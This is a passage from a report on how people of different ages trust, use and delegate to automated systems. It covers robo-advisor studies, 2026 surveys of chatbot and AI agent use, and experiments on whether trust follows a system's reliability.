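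Bianchi and Brière also calculate that the robo-advisor reduced the gap in returns between old and young investors by 74%. Before subscribing, the older group had earned 0.74 points more a year. They multiply each group's gain by its subscription rate and find that the average benefit is 0.55 points larger for the young. But they use the inflated rates of 41% and 39%. With the corrected rates of 7.3% and 6.8%, the difference in average benefit is about 0.10 points, and the gap narrows by 14%. Among all employees with access to the service, of whom 2.3% subscribed, the gap would narrow by about 4%.

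In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (2024), Reher and Sokolinski studied a large US robo-advisor that had lowered the minimum needed to open an account. The change brought in middle-class investors but not poor ones. Using an economic model, they estimated that middle-aged investors gained three times as much welfare as Millennials. The French study measured returns instead. Welfare is normally lower when risk is higher, all else equal, so the two results can both be correct. Neither shows that gains peak in middle age, because the French study compares only two ages below retirement and the American result compares middle-aged investors only with younger ones.

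### Counting people or counting money

A robo-advisor can have mostly young users and still manage mostly older people's money. The table shows an invented market with 1,000 people in each age group.

| | Age 28 | Age 50 | Age 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group using a robo-advisor | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| Users | 200 | 120 | 50 |
| Average balance | $10,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Total balance | $2 million | $12 million | $20 million |
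| Share of all users | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Share of all assets | 6% | 35% | 59% |

Use of robo-advisors falls steeply with age, but older users tend to have more money invested through them. The average user is 41, but the average age is 62 when users are weighted by their assets. A company estimating how many people need help with its app should look at the number of users, while a regulator worried about losses from a faulty algorithm should look at assets.

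If the service requires a balance of at least $50,000 and everyone in a group has the group's average balance, all the 28-year-olds are excluded. The average age of users then rises from 41 to 56, although nobody's willingness to delegate has changed. A minimum balance, or a client base built from retirement savers, could therefore produce customers as old as Vanguard's even in a population where young people are the most willing to delegate.

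Surveys by firms that sell robo-advice are weak evidence on either measure. They may cover only the firms' own customers or count any investment app as a robo-advisor, and the firms have an interest in reporting high demand. Even an accurate survey of users would be little help in estimating assets unless it also asked how much each person had invested.

### An algorithm, a person or both

Experiments avoid the problem of differing client bases by offering everyone the same choices. In *Robo-Advisor Adoption, Willingness to Pay, and Trust*, Ben-David and Sade (2019) presented identical financial advice as coming from an algorithm, a human or a combination of the two. They measured people's willingness to adopt each kind of adviser and how much they would pay for it. They ran the experiments online and in a laboratory, some before the COVID-19 pandemic and some at its outbreak.

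Before the pandemic, readiness to adopt robo-advisors and willingness to pay for them differed by age and gender. The study compared three age brackets, according to Klement's newsletter *The future of robo-advisors, part 2*. Klement had expected younger investors to be much more open to machine-based investing, and concluded that this was mostly but not entirely correct.

At the outbreak of the pandemic, people were more willing to adopt a financial adviser and cared less about which kind. Ben-David and Sade found no aversion to algorithms then. An age gap in preferences for human or automated advice may therefore shrink in a crisis, as the age gap in fear of self-driving cars did after the Uber crash. A survey taken in a calm year could overstate how many older people would refuse a robo-advisor when markets are falling.

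The account records partly support this. Vanguard clients were more likely to join when markets were volatile, and those who joined then were less likely to leave. The French subscribers, however, were less likely to follow recommendations when markets were falling. Volatile markets thus seem to make people want an adviser without making them more willing to follow its recommendations. In such periods, it matters more whether the service trades automatically or waits for approval.

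Ben-David and Sade use willingness to pay as a measure of trust, which works only if people have similar amounts at stake. Under the decision rule, the most a person should pay is the net value of delegating. If two investors both think an algorithm is two percentage points less likely than they are to make a serious mistake, and effort plays no part, the service is worth $100 to the one who could lose $5,000 and $1,000 to the one who could lose $50,000. Outside an experiment, older investors might pay more simply because they have more money to protect.

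### Asking an AI assistant about investments

Someone who asks a general AI assistant such as ChatGPT for a portfolio must decide what financial details to give, place the trades and remember to rebalance. Many people may not complete these steps. Rossi and Utkus cite a study in which very few German households followed the unbiased investment advice they were given, and conclude that advice works much better when a service carries it out automatically.

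According to Pew's 2026 figures, 61% of US adults aged 30 to 49 and 23% of those aged 65 and over use chatbots, so the shares who ask an AI assistant about investments can be no higher. If a third of the users in each group asked about investments, the shares would be 20% and 8%. The gap would be smaller if older users asked about money more often, which is possible because many of them must manage savings and decide how quickly to spend them.

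Even with the larger gap, a mistaken answer from an assistant could put more of the older group's money at risk, although far fewer older people had asked. With the invented market's average balances of $100,000 for the younger group and $400,000 for the older group, the people asking an assistant would hold a total of about $2 million per 100 younger adults and about $3 million per 100 older adults.

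Brokerage records are less useful for studying advice from chatbots, because they show the trade but not the conversation that led to it. They may also be misleading about who delegates, since a 35-year-old who follows a chatbot's suggestions and a 65-year-old who picks funds without help would both appear to manage their own investments.

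## AI assistants and AI agents

AI assistants are now common enough for national surveys to show who uses them, how often and for what. There is less evidence about AI agents. Most of the data by age covers whether people say they would be willing to use them, and the answers depend so much on the question that one poll can find three times as many willing people as another.

### Who uses assistants most

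Three US surveys from 2026 measured frequent AI use in the same four age groups. Gottfried and colleagues report daily chatbot use among the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the share of 1,320 adults who had used AI almost every day in the month before their interview in June or July. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives the share of 1,690 adults who used AI tools several times a day.

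| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily (Gottfried and colleagues) | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Almost every day (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 14% | 23% | 13% | 11% |
| Several times a day (Verasight) | 17% | 23% | 16% | 10% |

In Pew's survey, people aged 30 to 49 led the under-30s by only three points, which could be chance, but they also came first in the other two surveys.

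Employment may explain why daily use peaks in middle adulthood. In Pew's survey, 41% of employed adults under 30 used chatbots for work, as did 43% of those aged 30 to 49, 29% of those aged 50 to 64 and 18% of those 65 and over. People are also more likely to have a job in their thirties and forties than in their twenties. If 65%, 80%, 70% and 20% of the four groups are employed, then 27%, 34%, 20% and 4% of all adults in those groups use chatbots for work, which is close to the pattern of daily use. Daily users and work users are not necessarily the same people, but the peak could arise even if middle-aged adults are no more enthusiastic about AI than other adults.

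The time of year may matter too. The Annenberg center had interviewed nearly all the same people in February and March, when 25% of the under-30s used AI almost every day. By summer that share had fallen by 11 percentage points, about twice the fall in any other age group, possibly because students were on holiday. The size of the drop is uncertain because each round included only about 210 young adults, but a difference between spring and summer surveys could reflect the end of term rather than a change in attitudes.

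Much of the age gap reflects whether people use chatbots at all. Dividing Pew's figures for each age group by the share of that group that uses chatbots gives the figures for users alone.

| Share of chatbot users who | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use them daily | 47% | 56% | 45% | 30% |
| Are extremely or very confident using them | 47% | 38% | 29% | 26% |
| Get medical advice from them | 41% | 41% | 40% | 48% |
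| Get news from them | 23% | 28% | 31% | 35% |
| Get emotional support or advice from them | 30% | 21% | 10% | 9% |

Among all adults, those under 30 were about five times as likely as those aged 65 and over to feel very confident (31% against 6%), but among chatbot users they were less than twice as likely. Users aged 50 to 64 were about as likely to use chatbots daily as users under 30, and the oldest users asked for medical advice at least as often as any other age group.

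Emotional support is the only use still found mainly among young people. A poll by KFF, a US health-policy organisation, found a similar pattern for mental health information. In the past year, 28% of adults under 30 had used AI to find information about their mental health, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and about 10% of those 50 and over. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* reports a sample of 1,343 adults.

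The 23% of people aged 65 and over who use chatbots are probably more enthusiastic about technology than the rest of their age group. If more cautious people join them, average confidence and daily use among older users could fall even as the number of users grows.

### Attitudes that diverge from use

Young adults use AI heavily but are more pessimistic than older adults about its effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39%, 38% and 35% in the three older groups. Only 14% of those under 30 expected a positive effect. People aged 65 and over were the most likely to give no opinion, at 21% compared with 8% of the youngest group. Among people who did give an opinion, the three older groups hardly differed, with 43% to 44% of each negative, compared with 52% of those under 30.

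Young adults were also more likely to say AI's effect on them personally was negative (37%, compared with 28% to 30% in the older groups). Similar shares of each age group (61% to 65%) said AI was advancing too quickly. But about 30% of chatbot users under 30 said chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with about 9% of users aged 65 and over.

Young adults were not always the more worried group. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) tracks the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Its latest figures come from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

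| More concerned than excited | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2024 the oldest group was 20 points more concerned than the youngest. Two years later the gap was 4 points, because concern had risen by 16 points among under-30s and had not changed among those aged 65 and over. Concern fell by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64. Like the rise in fear of self-driving cars after the Uber crash, this was a period effect that differed by age. Expectations about jobs may be one cause. In McClain and Park's figures, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% to 73% over the same two years, while the share in the oldest group grew from 58% to 63%.

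Chatbot use grew at all ages in those years, while concern fell in the 50–64 group and rose among the under-30s.

People who use AI more are more positive about it. In the Annenberg center's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. If age made no difference beyond its link to use, 38% of under-30s and 42% of people aged 65 and over would have expected a negative effect. The actual figures were 47% and 30%. Young adults were more pessimistic than their use would suggest and older adults less so, by enough to reverse the expected order.

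Pessimism about society may have little effect on delegation, because the decision rule has no term for jobs or the country's future. A 25-year-old who expects AI to destroy careers can still save an hour by letting it fill in a form, and may feel more pressure to learn how to use it. Some people refuse a technology on principle, which could be included in the rule as a drawback of using it, but judging by the figures for young adults, this drawback usually seems small compared with the convenience.

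Fear of losing control of AI seems more closely related to delegation, and it rises with age. In Verasight's survey, 34% of respondents under 30 were very concerned about AI systems acting in ways that humans could no longer control or shut down, compared with 43% of those aged 30 to 49, 52% of those aged 50 to 64 and 56% of those aged 65 and over. The question was about AI in general, though, and someone who worries about runaway systems might not worry about an agent that orders groceries.

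Trust in AI's accuracy shows no consistent age pattern. In Verasight's survey, people aged 30 to 49 were the most likely to agree that AI tools give them accurate information (50%, against 41% to 43% in the other groups). In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025, people aged 30 to 44 were the least likely to have at least some trust in information from AI (42%, against 55% of those under 30, 55% at 45 to 59 and 50% at 60 and over). NORC attributes the low figure to informed scepticism among Millennials who have seen technology bubbles burst, but that explanation would also have to fit Verasight's opposite result seven months later. Different wording, slightly different age bands and samples of only a few hundred people per group are enough to explain both results.

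### From comparing prices to placing orders

In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 US adults whether they trusted AI in retail, both to give advice and to act for them. Overall, 65% trusted it to compare prices across stores, 59% to find items, 44% to recommend products and 35% to handle problems with an order. Only 14% trusted it to place orders for them.

Older generations were more likely to trust AI just to compare prices, with 75% of Gen X and 66% of Baby Boomers doing so, compared with 51% of Gen Z. But Gen Z was the most likely of all generations to trust AI to place orders, at 20%, compared with 12% of Boomers.

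Whether this reversal is real depends on who answered the question about tasks. YouGov's article presents the results as those of Americans in general but does not state which respondents received that question. Oddly, only 26% of the sample said they trusted AI in retail, but 65% trusted it to compare prices. People may well distrust AI in general and still accept it for one simple job. But the same figures could arise if YouGov asked about tasks only among people who had already expressed some trust. The table shows what would follow in that case.

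| | Gen Z | Baby Boomers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI in retail | 29% | 20% |
| Trust it to compare prices | 51% | 66% |
| Trust it to place orders | 20% | 12% |
| Compare prices, if only those who trust AI in retail answered | 15% of the generation | 13% |
| Place orders, on the same assumption | 6% of the generation | 2% |
| Trust it with orders, per 100 who trust it with prices | 39 | 18 |

If everyone answered, Boomers trust AI more than Gen Z does with prices but less with orders. If only people who trusted AI in retail answered, Gen Z trusts it slightly more with both. Each generation would then include only about 70 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of an eight-point difference.

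The last row is the same under either assumption. Trust is lower for placing orders than for comparing prices in both generations, but the drop is much larger among Boomers.

The decision rule could explain that steeper fall. A shopper can check a price comparison in seconds and loses little if it is wrong, because they have not bought anything yet. An order commits money, and correcting a mistake may mean returning a parcel or disputing a charge. If older shoppers find returns and disputes more troublesome, or are less sure of noticing a mistake, they will be more reluctant to let the agent order, even if they think its comparisons are excellent.

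Older people's lead on price comparison does not extend to advice in general. *Older Adults’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice* (Cerino, Felts and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,008 Americans aged 18 to 96 and found that average trust in AI's advice declined with age. Among those aged 60 and over, 36% considered AI a valid source of advice and 35% did not trust it at all to advise them well. "Advice" may bring to mind personal matters with no correct answer, whereas a price can be checked. People who have used price-comparison websites for years may also not think of the task as AI giving advice.

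In another YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, 48% of Gen Z and Millennials said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them, compared with 33% of Boomers. YouGov designed the survey's five questions with Michael Nevski, a director of global insights at the payments company Visa, for an episode of a YouGov talk show. The article does not include information on who paid for the survey. Visa has an interest in the results because it could earn fees when agents pay by card.

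Overall, 42% said they were likely to let AI buy for them, three times the 14% who trusted it to place orders in the earlier poll. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options, since only 12% were "very likely" and the other 30% chose "somewhat likely", which is a weak commitment.

The two polls differ much less in their age gaps than in the overall share of people who said yes. On the log-odds scale, the gap between younger people and Boomers is 0.61 in the December poll and 0.63 in the survey with Visa, although the younger group in the December figure is Gen Z alone. In percentage points, the gaps are 8 and 15, but they look so different only because many more people said yes in the survey with Visa. A forecaster could therefore use the log-odds age gap from either poll but would need a good reason to use the overall share from one.

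Among the 42% of adults who were likely to let AI buy for them, 67% would use a setting that sends purchases above a certain amount to a person for review, and 81% would not let the AI spend more than $100 without authorization. That leaves 19% of this group, or about 8% of all adults, who would let an agent spend more than $100 alone. YouGov did not break these answers down by age, so it is unclear whether Boomers in this group want tighter limits than its younger members.

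Some household devices that use AI already act without a user approving each action. In Pew's February survey, smart thermostats with AI features were most common among people aged 30 to 49 (15%) and least common among those under 30 (7%). Among people under 30, 9% had a robot vacuum at home, compared with 15% of those aged 30 to 49, 14% of those aged 50 to 64 and 12% of those 65 and over. The oldest group was only about a third as likely as the youngest to use a chatbot but at least as likely to have a robot vacuum, so older people's low use of chatbots does not extend to every automated device. Owning a home and having money to furnish it probably matter more here than age.

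### Money, travel and health

The evidence on age differences is less clear for letting agents handle more serious matters. In March 2026, CBS News and YouGov gave 2,500 adults a list of things AI might do. According to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, people were fairly comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online and much less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. The article reports "only slight differences by age" in these views.

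That is surprising for taxis, because in the Marist poll people aged 60 and over were about four times as likely as those under 30 to rule out trying one. The CBS News article gives no age figures, so "slight" could mean a few points or ten. The questions also differ, and someone uncomfortable with driverless taxis may still be willing to try one out of curiosity.

A YouGov survey of 1,126 adult citizens in June 2026 asked what people would let AI do without any human review. 28% would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, and the same share would let it handle their calls and messages and reply for them. Among people who used AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate for them, compared with 8% of those who never used it.

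YouGov's article does not break down these answers by age, but a rough calculation can estimate the age gap that differences in AI use alone would produce. It combines YouGov's two rates with Pew's shares of daily users and non-users in each age group, and assumes a rate of 46% for occasional users, the figure needed to reach the overall 28%. On that basis, 35% of adults under 30 and 17% of those aged 65 and over would let AI negotiate a major purchase. This 18-point gap is close to the 15-point gap in the survey with Visa, so differences in use could account for the whole generation gap in willingness to let AI make purchases.

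Giving older people chatbots might not close the gap, because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it daily. The calculation also assumes that daily users of every age are equally willing to delegate. The same assumption was badly wrong for people's outlook on AI, where young adults were more negative than their use implied. If they are also less willing to delegate than their use implies, the true age gap would be smaller than 18 points, which might explain why CBS News found so little difference.

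Other polls suggest how willingness varies by task, but they don't give age figures. PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants* reports that about one in four consumers would let an AI agent plan travel or manage health and wellness information, and about one in five would let it manage finances or banking. People more familiar with AI were much less likely to say they wouldn't let an agent do anything.

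There is a similar drop between seeking AI advice about money and acting on it. *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, a Verasight survey of 1,000 adults in March 2026, found that 11% had used AI to research investment options and 5% had made a specific investment based on what they learned. Even these 5% had taken advice rather than delegated. If about half of adults use chatbots, the 11% is a little over a fifth of users, less than the third assumed earlier in estimating how many people ask an assistant about investments.

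Willingness can also look different when the decision belongs to an institution. In the June poll, 25% of people would let AI decide without oversight whether to approve them for a mortgage or loan. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found that fewer than one in ten would allow AI to make final loan decisions without human supervision. A person may accept a fast automated answer to their own application and still oppose the practice in general. Neither figure measures delegation in the ordinary sense, because the bank would be handing over the decision.

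### Work handed from people to AI

Across surveys, older workers use AI less, but the age at which use begins to fall varies. In NORC's November 2025 data, 58% of those under 30, 58% of those aged 30 to 44 and 59% of those aged 45 to 59 used AI at their workplace at least occasionally, compared with 37% of those 60 and over. The figure for ages 45 to 59 was up from 40% in April. In Pew's survey, three months after NORC's November survey, employed people aged 50 to 64 used AI much less than those in their thirties and forties.

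PaymentsJournal's *What Generation Uses AI for Work-Related Tasks?* (2025) reports a mid-career peak in a North American survey by the research firm Javelin. Business use of "AI/agentic tools" was 22% at ages 18 to 24, 27% at 25 to 34, 31% at 35 to 44, 21% at 45 to 54, 10% at 55 to 64 and 4% at 65 and over. PaymentsJournal gives no sample size. The category also combines assistants with agents, so the peak may be weak evidence about agents, which were much less common in 2025. If the percentages include people without jobs, differences in employment would explain part of the peak, as they may for daily chatbot use.

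The best measure of delegation at work comes from *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), based on a July survey of 1,106 employed adults by the AI research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. For each of ten common tasks, workers said whether AI now did all or nearly all of something that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said this had happened for at least one task. The most common were data analysis (7.1% of respondents), reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

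AI usually did only part of a task. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for that work, but only 10% had it do most or all of it. For every other task, that share was below 7%. Surveys that count any use of AI at work therefore greatly overstate delegation. Workers reported saving time in 53% of cases when AI did most or all of a task, compared with 37% when it only assisted. Epoch AI points out that people may delegate more when they are trying to save time, so the extra delegation may not be the cause of the savings.

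Epoch AI's report breaks these results down by task but not by age. Ipsos (2026) weighted the sample by age, among other characteristics, using bands of 18 to 29, 30 to 44, 45 to 59 and 60 and over. Even so, with about 275 workers in each band and a rate near 20%, a difference between two bands would have to be roughly seven points before it was unlikely to be due to chance.

The age pattern might also differ from that of AI use, because workers can only move a task from a person to AI if they used to give it to someone else. Managers and senior staff have more such tasks. For example, if 30% of workers aged 25 used to pass some work to others and half of those have since given some of it to AI, the rate is 15%. If 60% of workers aged 50 used to pass work on and only a third of those have switched to AI, the rate is 20%. The older workers would then score higher although they are less ready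 to switch. A 25-year-old who has an agent write every report may not count, because they had always written the reports themselves.

Repeated surveys could soon show whether older workers are catching up. Epoch AI began a monthly survey series in October 2026 with 2,015 adults and plans to ask the same core questions each time (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026). Epoch AI changed several questions from its March and July surveys, so differences between those results and the new series may reflect the wording.

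### Records of assistants and agents

Message records show how often people use AI without relying on their memory. OpenAI publishes such records for ChatGPT by users' self-reported age. In the first quarter of 2026, people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages, but the share from people over 35 was growing, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). The number of messages increased in every age group.

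The shift extends well beyond the United States. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) compares 111 countries and reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose in almost all of them within a year. It rose by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia, and nearly three-quarters of European countries had larger increases than the average country. In Southeast Asia, the share rose only slightly in six of eight countries and fell in Singapore. OpenAI describes the average increase as "a 5% higher share", which could mean five percentage points or one-twentieth of the earlier share.

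Ageing alone cannot explain the changes in France and Czechia. If people aged 18 to 34 send 60% of messages, each year of age in that range accounts for about 3.5% of all messages. As the 34-year-olds turn 35, they could add at most about 3.5 points a year to the older group's share, and less once new 18-year-olds join the younger group. A rise of more than 10 points requires older people to increase their messages faster than younger people.

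The over-35s' share of messages could have grown without more older people starting to use ChatGPT. Existing older users may be writing more, or younger users may have moved some of their work to other companies' assistants. The data also exclude accounts that employers provide. If a firm gives ChatGPT accounts to its staff and most of them are under 35, their work messages drop out of the data and the over-35s' share rises, even if nobody's usage changes. The data also omit people who do not give their age, and they may differ from those who do.

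OpenAI separates "asking" (seeking information) from "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task). People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Since retired people send no work messages, older users as a whole probably do more asking, even if a 60-year-old employee and a 30-year-old colleague use ChatGPT in the same way. "Doing" is broader than delegation to an agent, because it includes having ChatGPT edit a paragraph that the user will then read and send.

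Data on the use of AI agents so far reveal more about occupation and country than about age. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that let agents act in other software, cites research on the agent in Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. People used the agent mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations, and more in richer countries. This suggests that many users are of working age, but people in such occupations range from their twenties to their sixties.

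ChatGPT's records cannot fill the gap because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, leaves out Codex, the company's coding agent. A programmer who hands most of a day's work to Codex and asks ChatGPT one question appears in the data as having sent a single message.

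## How closely trust follows reliability at different ages

Surveys and usage records show how much people of different ages trust and use automated systems, but not whether they rely on a system when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. To measure that, researchers need to know when the system was right, which is easiest in an experiment where they control its errors.

### A measure of calibration

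One measure of calibration is how often people rely on a system when it is right, minus how often they rely on it when it is wrong. Suppose two groups each see 100 answers from an AI assistant, 80 of which are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All answers accepted | 80% | 80% |
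| Difference between right and wrong | 50 points | 0 points |

Both groups accept 80% of the assistant's answers, which matches its accuracy, so on average both appear to rely on it the right amount. But Group B accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, and would do just as well by rejecting a fifth of the answers at random. Only Group A's reliance has what Lee and See call resolution, meaning here that the group accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

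The difference is most informative when shown with the two rates behind it. A group that accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones also scores 50 points, but it rejects far more right answers than Group A does. Which group is better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

People can score well by noticing when a particular answer is wrong, or by learning which tasks a system does badly and relying on it less for those. Age may affect these abilities differently, since decades of knowledge could help an older person spot a wrong answer, while a weaker memory could make it harder to keep track of where a system has failed.

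Researchers need many wrong answers to estimate how often people rely on them. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a participant must see about 400 answers to get 20 wrong ones. With 20 right and 20 wrong answers per person and 100 people in each age group, a study could reliably detect an age difference of about 8 points, assuming people's true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. But the assistant would then be wrong half the time, and participants may treat it differently from one that rarely fails. Some researchers avoid the problem by asking people to rate stories about machines that work or fail.

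### Stories about machines that fail

In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) gave 146 people 16 short stories about technology in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The participants were civilian students and military academy cadets, both averaging about 19 years old, and older adults averaging about 70. In one story, a pacemaker adjusts to its owner's activity without trouble. In another, a weather radio warns a rancher about a storm 500 miles away. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character should trust the technology.

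| Average trust | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable technology | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Unreliable technology | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| All stories | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Reliable minus unreliable | 2.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The students and cadets had almost the same average trust, but only the students' ratings followed reliability. Since the cadets were as young as the students, old age cannot be the only reason that people ignore reliability. Pak and colleagues suggest that military training may lead cadets to treat automation as a teammate.

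Neither the cadets nor the older adults seem to have answered carelessly, since both groups rated different kinds of technology differently. Cadets' ratings averaged 5.8 for systems that only supplied information and 3.5 for systems that made decisions or acted. Older adults' ratings varied widely with a machine's purpose but hardly at all with whether it had worked, averaging 6.3 for transport technology and 3.8 for health technology.

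Pak and colleagues interpret the older adults' ratings as a sign of complacency. The usual explanation for complacency in old age is that declining working memory makes failures harder to notice. That explanation fits poorly here, because the stories described the failures outright and participants could take as long as they liked. The ratings may partly reflect how useful older adults found the automation. Pak and colleagues cite a study in which older drivers trusted an imperfect system for reducing distraction, perhaps because it helped them keep driving.

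The reliable and unreliable stories also involved different devices, so people's opinions of pacemakers or weather radios could have influenced the comparison. A single failure is also weak evidence about a device that someone knows well. Suppose two people expect a device to work 95% of the time, one based on the equivalent of 100 past uses and the other on only 4. One more failure should lower their estimates to about 94% and 76%, respectively. An older person who barely changes a rating may just have a firmer opinion, and Pak and colleagues did not measure how firm opinions were.

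*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a later study by several of the same researchers, used eight stories about self-driving cars. In one, the car drives through a road closure marked only by a small cone, hits some cones and parks itself. The 86 younger adults (average age 28) and 52 older adults (average age 71.5) did not differ significantly in average trust. Both groups had more trust in cars that worked than in cars that failed, but the younger adults lowered their trust more after failures.

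The age difference was much smaller than in the earlier study by Pak and colleagues. In the statistical model's baseline scenario, the two groups' responses to a failure differed by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 points between the students and older adults in that study. The groups also differed in ways other than age. The younger adults came from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, while the older adults were people willing and able to take part in research.

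In both age groups, failures lowered trust only in the high-risk stories, which involved fast roads or heavy traffic. Researchers who asked only about failures on quiet streets might therefore conclude that trust doesn't follow reliability in either group.

Both studies included a questionnaire on complacency about automation, but the scores did not predict which age group would react less to failures. In the self-driving study, the younger adults scored slightly higher for complacency, yet reacted more to failures. In the study by Pak and colleagues, students and older adults had nearly the same scores, although their reactions differed greatly.

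### An hour with an imperfect alarm

People may react differently to errors they experience themselves. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had 60 adults aged 18 to 24 and 60 aged 65 to 75 operate a simulated agricultural vehicle for an hour. They had to keep a drifting square inside a box while avoiding deer, with an automatic alarm to help them. They could press a key to look outside, but this took their attention off the square. Sanchez counted them as relying on the alarm when they did not look.

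The hour consisted of 240 events lasting 15 seconds each. The system made 11 errors, so it was right 95.4% of the time. Half the participants got ten false alarms and one miss, in which a deer appeared but no alarm sounded, and the other half got ten misses and one false alarm.

| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 51 (98%) |
| Silences that were right | 179 of 180 (99%) | 179 of 189 (95%) |

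The two versions were equally reliable overall, but a well-calibrated participant would have treated them differently. If the errors were mostly false alarms, the participant would have looked outside when the alarm sounded and relied on its silence. If they were mostly misses, the participant would have acted on alarms at once and looked outside more during silent periods.

When errors occurred throughout the hour, younger adults whose system's errors were mostly misses checked most alarms during the first half hour, then increasingly acted on alarms without looking. Older adults with the same kind of system kept checking most alarms until the end. When the system was silent, however, both age groups adjusted within the first half hour, and those whose system rarely missed a deer looked outside less.

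Overall, older adults relied on alarms less than younger adults did and on silence about equally. They nevertheless rated the system higher for trust and reliability, so the ratings alone would have suggested the wrong age difference in behaviour.

The older adults' extra checking was a mistake in the version where most errors were misses. Only one alarm in 51 was false, so checking gained them almost nothing and took time away from the square. In the version where most errors were false alarms, one alarm in six was false and acting on a false alarm caused a collision, so checking was often a sensible precaution. Averaging older adults' reliance on alarms across the two versions therefore mixes underreliance with good judgement.

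Sanchez concludes that older adults take longer to adjust, but do so once they have had time to build up trust. The evidence that they eventually adjust is mixed. Older adults whose system made errors from the start showed no clear move towards relying on alarms within the hour, even when the system made no errors in the second half. Each combination of age, error type and timing also had only ten people, so the estimates of how quickly each group adjusted are rough.

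The timing of errors affected older adults' opinions more than younger adults'. Older adults who encountered all the errors in the second half of the hour rated the system as less reliable than other older adults did, while younger adults' estimates did not differ significantly with timing. Sanchez also cites earlier research in which older adults trusted automation less than younger adults did when its reliability was poor. If older people rate good systems higher and poor systems lower than younger people do, their opinions follow reliability more closely.

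The story-based studies found the reverse. A likely reason is that Sanchez's participants experienced ten or more errors themselves and lost points for those they didn't catch, whereas people reading a story learned of one failure that happened to somebody else.

Experience with a task can change behaviour without changing trust. Sanchez ran the same simulation with farmers. They relied on alarms less than younger adults with no farming experience did, but the two groups did not differ in trust or in their estimates of the system's reliability. Sanchez suggests that farmers may take any error as a sign of a permanent fault.

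After learning a system's usual errors, participants often failed to catch the single error of the opposite type. Someone who has found that a system never misses a deer has little reason to keep looking for them, just as a driver may stop watching the road after months of faultless driver assistance.

### Trust in other people

More research has examined trust in general, usually trust in other people. Bailey and Leon, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust*, combined 38 data sets and found that older adults were more trusting than young adults by 0.22 standard deviations (g = 0.22). The difference was 0.31 when cues to trustworthiness were neutral, 0.33 when they were negative, and 0.15 when they were positive, though the last was not statistically significant. A difference of 0.33 means that about 63% of older adults are more trusting than the average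 young adult.

If older people's extra trust is greatest when the cues are bad, they are worse than young adults at telling trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the three estimates come from separate analyses, which may include different studies, and the difference between 0.33 and 0.15 could be due to chance.

Even if the difference is real, it is only 0.18 standard deviations. In the stories about technology, the gap between students' and older adults' reactions to unreliability was more than one standard deviation, about six times as large. Either people judge machines very differently from how they judge other people, or the stories exaggerated the effect of age.

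*The trust trap*, a Western Sydney University article about the meta-analysis, reports that older adults were more trusting in response to both genuine cues, such as past behaviour, and superficial ones, such as a person's face. Misleading appearances therefore do not seem to be the only reason for their greater trust. The article also describes research in which a brain region associated with gut feelings about risk was less active in older adults when they saw untrustworthy-looking faces. That might help to explain their trust in strangers, but it may not apply to the many automated systems that have no face.

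Slower learning is another possible explanation. In *Age-group differences in trust-related decision-making and learning*, 143 younger and 129 older adults played versions of the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players learn from experience which decks lose money in the long run. Some versions added faces as cues, and in one the faces were misleading. Older adults did worse in every version, and the misleading faces put them at a further disadvantage.

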